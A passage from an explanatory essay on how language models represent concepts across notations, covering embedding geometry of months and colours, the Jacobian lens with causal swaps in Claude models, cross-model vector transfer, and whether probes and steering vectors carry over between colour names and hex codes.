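where P(i, j) is how often the two words occur close together and P(i) and P(j) are how often each occurs. The score is positive if the words appear together more often than chance would predict. For months, it depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January is to February roughly as June is to July.

Invented scores for four colour names show how this symmetry leads to a circle:

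| | Red | Chartreuse | Cyan | Blue violet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chartreuse | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cyan | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue violet | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Simple word-embedding models, which give each word one fixed vector, learn the strongest patterns in such a table. A pattern is a list of numbers that is only rescaled when the table multiplies it, and the scaling factor is the pattern's strength. The patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) both have a strength of 0.8. A third, (1, −1, 1, −1), has a strength of only 0.2, and centring removes the fourth, (1, 1, 1, 1). The two strongest patterns give each colour its coordinates. Apart from their scale, these are (1, 0) for red, (0, 1) for chartreuse, (−1, 0) for cyan and (0, −1) for blue violet, which form the same circle as in the invented four-dimensional model.

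Karkada and colleagues prove the general result for word-embedding models. They also find the predicted shapes for months and years in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. They mention the colour wheel as a similar case, but their experiments cover time and geography.

The same algebra extends to two notations. Suppose that codes have the same table of scores as names, and that the scores between names and codes are t times as large as those within each notation. If t is 0, no text connects names with codes, and each notation gets its own circle at right angles to the other. The two representations are still matched. If t is 1, the circles coincide. For values in between, the cosine between a name and its own code, after centring, is t.

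Names and codes are more likely to share a representation when the model has few dimensions for hue. The patterns they have in common have a strength of 0.8 × (1 + t), while the patterns that separate the circle of names from the circle of codes have a strength of 0.8 × (1 − t). If the model has only two dimensions for hue, even a small positive t puts both notations on the same circle, because the shared patterns are stronger.

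This account may not apply well to hex codes. It describes words that have their own vectors and reliable counts. Most hex codes consist of several tokens and are too rare for reliable counts, so a model has to use their digits to place them in the latent space.

The two notations also appear in different contexts. "Orange" appears near words such as "sunset" and "carrot", while #FF8C00 mostly appears in stylesheets, near "background-color" and other codes. How often two codes appear together depends on how designers combine colours, and codes for white, black and grey are very common. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve formed by the years had kinks around the two world wars because so many articles discuss the wars. Popular codes could distort a colour wheel in the same way.

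Another result makes the account more plausible for hex codes. Karkada and colleagues removed all the information about which months occur together, and the months still formed a circle. Other seasonal words were enough to produce it, since "ski" occurs more often near December and "beach" more often near August. Hex codes have similar clues in the comments and variable names around them, such as "warning-orange". These clues contain colour words, so the text that gave codes a colour wheel would also connect that wheel to the one for colour names.

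Tokenization also affects the structure of latent spaces. Gemma splits years into digits, and its vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were similar because the years end in the same digits. For US states, the strongest pattern in the vectors reflected whether a name had two tokens, as "New York" does. Hex codes vary in both their final digits and their number of tokens, so they would be at least as prone to such effects.

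### A common format for part of the processing

A model may also use a common representation for some tasks and not for others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides evidence of this in Claude models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the study for general readers. The idea of a global workspace comes from neuroscience, where it means a small store of information that many parts of the brain can use.

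To find such a store, the researchers looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A small change to an internal vector affects the scores of all the words that the model might write, now or later. The researchers measured these effects over a thousand prompts and averaged them:

J = average of (change in the final vector / change in the vector at this layer)

word probabilities = softmax(O · norm(J · h))

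As in the logit lens, O contains the stored token vectors, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The logit lens leaves out J and so assumes that all layers use the same directions. The new method, the Jacobian lens, uses J to correct for changes between layers. It also gives each word in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer, which researchers can use for causal swaps.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the vector's "spider" component with an "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the intended answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

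These directions are defined by their effect on output words, so some influence on the answer is built in. For example, the "spider" direction might already contain a little of the answer "8". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the hidden step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17 percent of the network's depth, so the model seems to use the animal to work out the number.

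Many different operations can use the same direction. Swapping the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 such swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside this common format, or its directions for them may differ from those for the number words. Either possibility matters for colour codes, because their channel values are numbers.

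The swaps had no effect on some tasks. Given a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 could name the language, name a famous author who wrote in that language, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language it named and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a similar test with line breaks, numbers appeared in the lens when the researchers asked how long a line was, but not when the model only had to break the lines correctly. Haiku 3.5 uses the curve that Gurnee and colleagues found for that second task.

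The study therefore supports a common format for only part of the processing. The word directions accounted for at most 10 percent of the variation in the model's vectors. They mattered most when the model had to report something or use it in an unfamiliar way, and the model could do routine tasks without them. The semantic hub is a broader idea, in which the middle layers do most of their processing in a common format.

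This suggests that notation may matter for only some questions about colour. A model asked to name a fruit with the colour #FF8C00 might first activate its direction for "orange", the same one it would use for the word "orange". It could convert the code to rgb(255, 140, 0) directly from the digits. If so, replacing the "orange" direction with the "blue" one after the model has read the code should change the fruit, perhaps to a blueberry, but not the RGB values.

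The lens did once show a word for something written in a very different notation, when it displayed a protein's biological function from its raw sequence of letters. But this is a single example, and it was not tested with a swap. The lens can also show only single-token concepts, so it can show "orange" but not a particular shade of it.

### Moving a fact from one model to another

Rotations can also connect separate models. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, neural networks converge on a common representation of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. Most of the evidence for it comes from comparing distances. *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one model can use another's vectors.

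They gave one model the prompt "The capital of Germany is", and recorded a second model's vector for "France". They converted this vector with a rotation R and a single scale s,

new vector = mean of receiving model + s R (vector − mean of sending model)

and put the result in place of the first model's vector for "Germany". If the conversion works, the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris". The swapped vector represents the country, so the receiving model still has to look up the capital itself.

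The researchers tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 models, using facts that both models in a pair knew. They fitted the map on some subjects and tested it on others. The converted vectors had a median success rate of 41 percent, compared with 55 percent for the receiving model's own vector for "France". Replacing a single vector often isn't enough to change the answer, so 55 percent is a fairer standard than 100 percent, and the converted vectors reached about three quarters of it. Random and shuffled rotations never exceeded 2.2 percent.

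Maps more flexible than a rotation rarely helped. Ridge regression was significantly better than the rotation for one pair of models and worse for 11. Rotating through a third model kept a median of 99 percent of the direct rotation's accuracy. The agreement between models is therefore largely in the shape of their representations, and it is close enough for one model to use another's vector.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found something similar for the word directions of the Jacobian lens. A rotation between language models, fitted on some words, preserved 92 percent of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. They also took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only Llama model, rotated it and added it to a vision-language model's vectors for a photo of a dog. The model's output then identified the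 animal as an elephant. The method also worked with image classifiers trained without any text, so training on paired pictures and captions can't fully explain the similarity.

These experiments strengthen the Platonic hypothesis because they show that the similarities are usable. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that agreement between models may partly reflect chance correlations, and suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would need a task-based analysis. Moving a fact and checking the answer is such a test. But the language models were trained on similar text, so their similarities may reflect how people write rather than reality.

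The results are less informative about two notations within one model. Nothing requires separate models to use the same directions. As Murphy and Brostow point out, one can change the coordinates at any layer of a network and adjust the later layers to match without changing the network's behaviour. A rotation between models is therefore the closest match one could expect. Within a single model, names and codes pass through the same later layers, so they could also share their directions.

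The experiments in *Plato's Key* also used the same notation for both models, which read country names in English. A colour version could take one model's vector for "dark orange", rotate it and insert it where another model has just read a hex code. If the rotated vector worked as well as one taken from a hex code, the shared shape would extend across notations as well as models.

### Reusing a probe or a steering vector

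Suppose a developer trains a probe on colour names to find red text on web pages. The probe should also recognise #FF0000 if names and hex codes share a representation. If their representations are separate and match only after a rotation, the developer has to fit that rotation first.

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, measured how training determines which of these happens. They trained small transformers on pairs of artificial languages that shared a high-level grammar, which stood for meaning, but had different words and low-level rules. They then tested whether a linear probe for part of this shared grammar transferred from one language to the other.

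When every training sentence was in a single language, the vectors for translations came to have similar neighbours, but the probe transferred poorly however much text the model had seen. It transferred well only when some sentences mixed the two languages, and the amount of training text required was roughly inversely proportional to the rate of mixing. This agrees with the algebra for two notations, in which the vectors can form matching shapes without any text that connects the notations, but need such text to share common directions.

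Colour names and codes occur together, for example in colour tables and code comments. By this account, a probe for hue should transfer best for colours that often appear in both notations. It might also transfer to rare codes, if the model works out their position from their digits and uses the same directions. The artificial languages can't settle this, because they have no equivalent of the exact formula linking a code's digits to its colour.

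Results from real models are mixed. Yuchi and colleagues trained probes for the size of numbers on one notation, and these transferred only partly to the other. Steering has worked better in some cases. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Sonnet 4.5 was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". Swapping the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long". This required no rotation, although it is one example with very common words.

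A developer can make a probe more likely to work across notations by training it on several at once. Removing what each layer carries over from the previous one may also help. Doshi and colleagues found that this made English sentences and their Polish or Romanian translations more similar in Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B, although they did not test whether it improves probe transfer in these models. The developer should still test the probe on a notation left out of its training, such as rgb(255, 0, 0) for a probe trained on names and hex codes.
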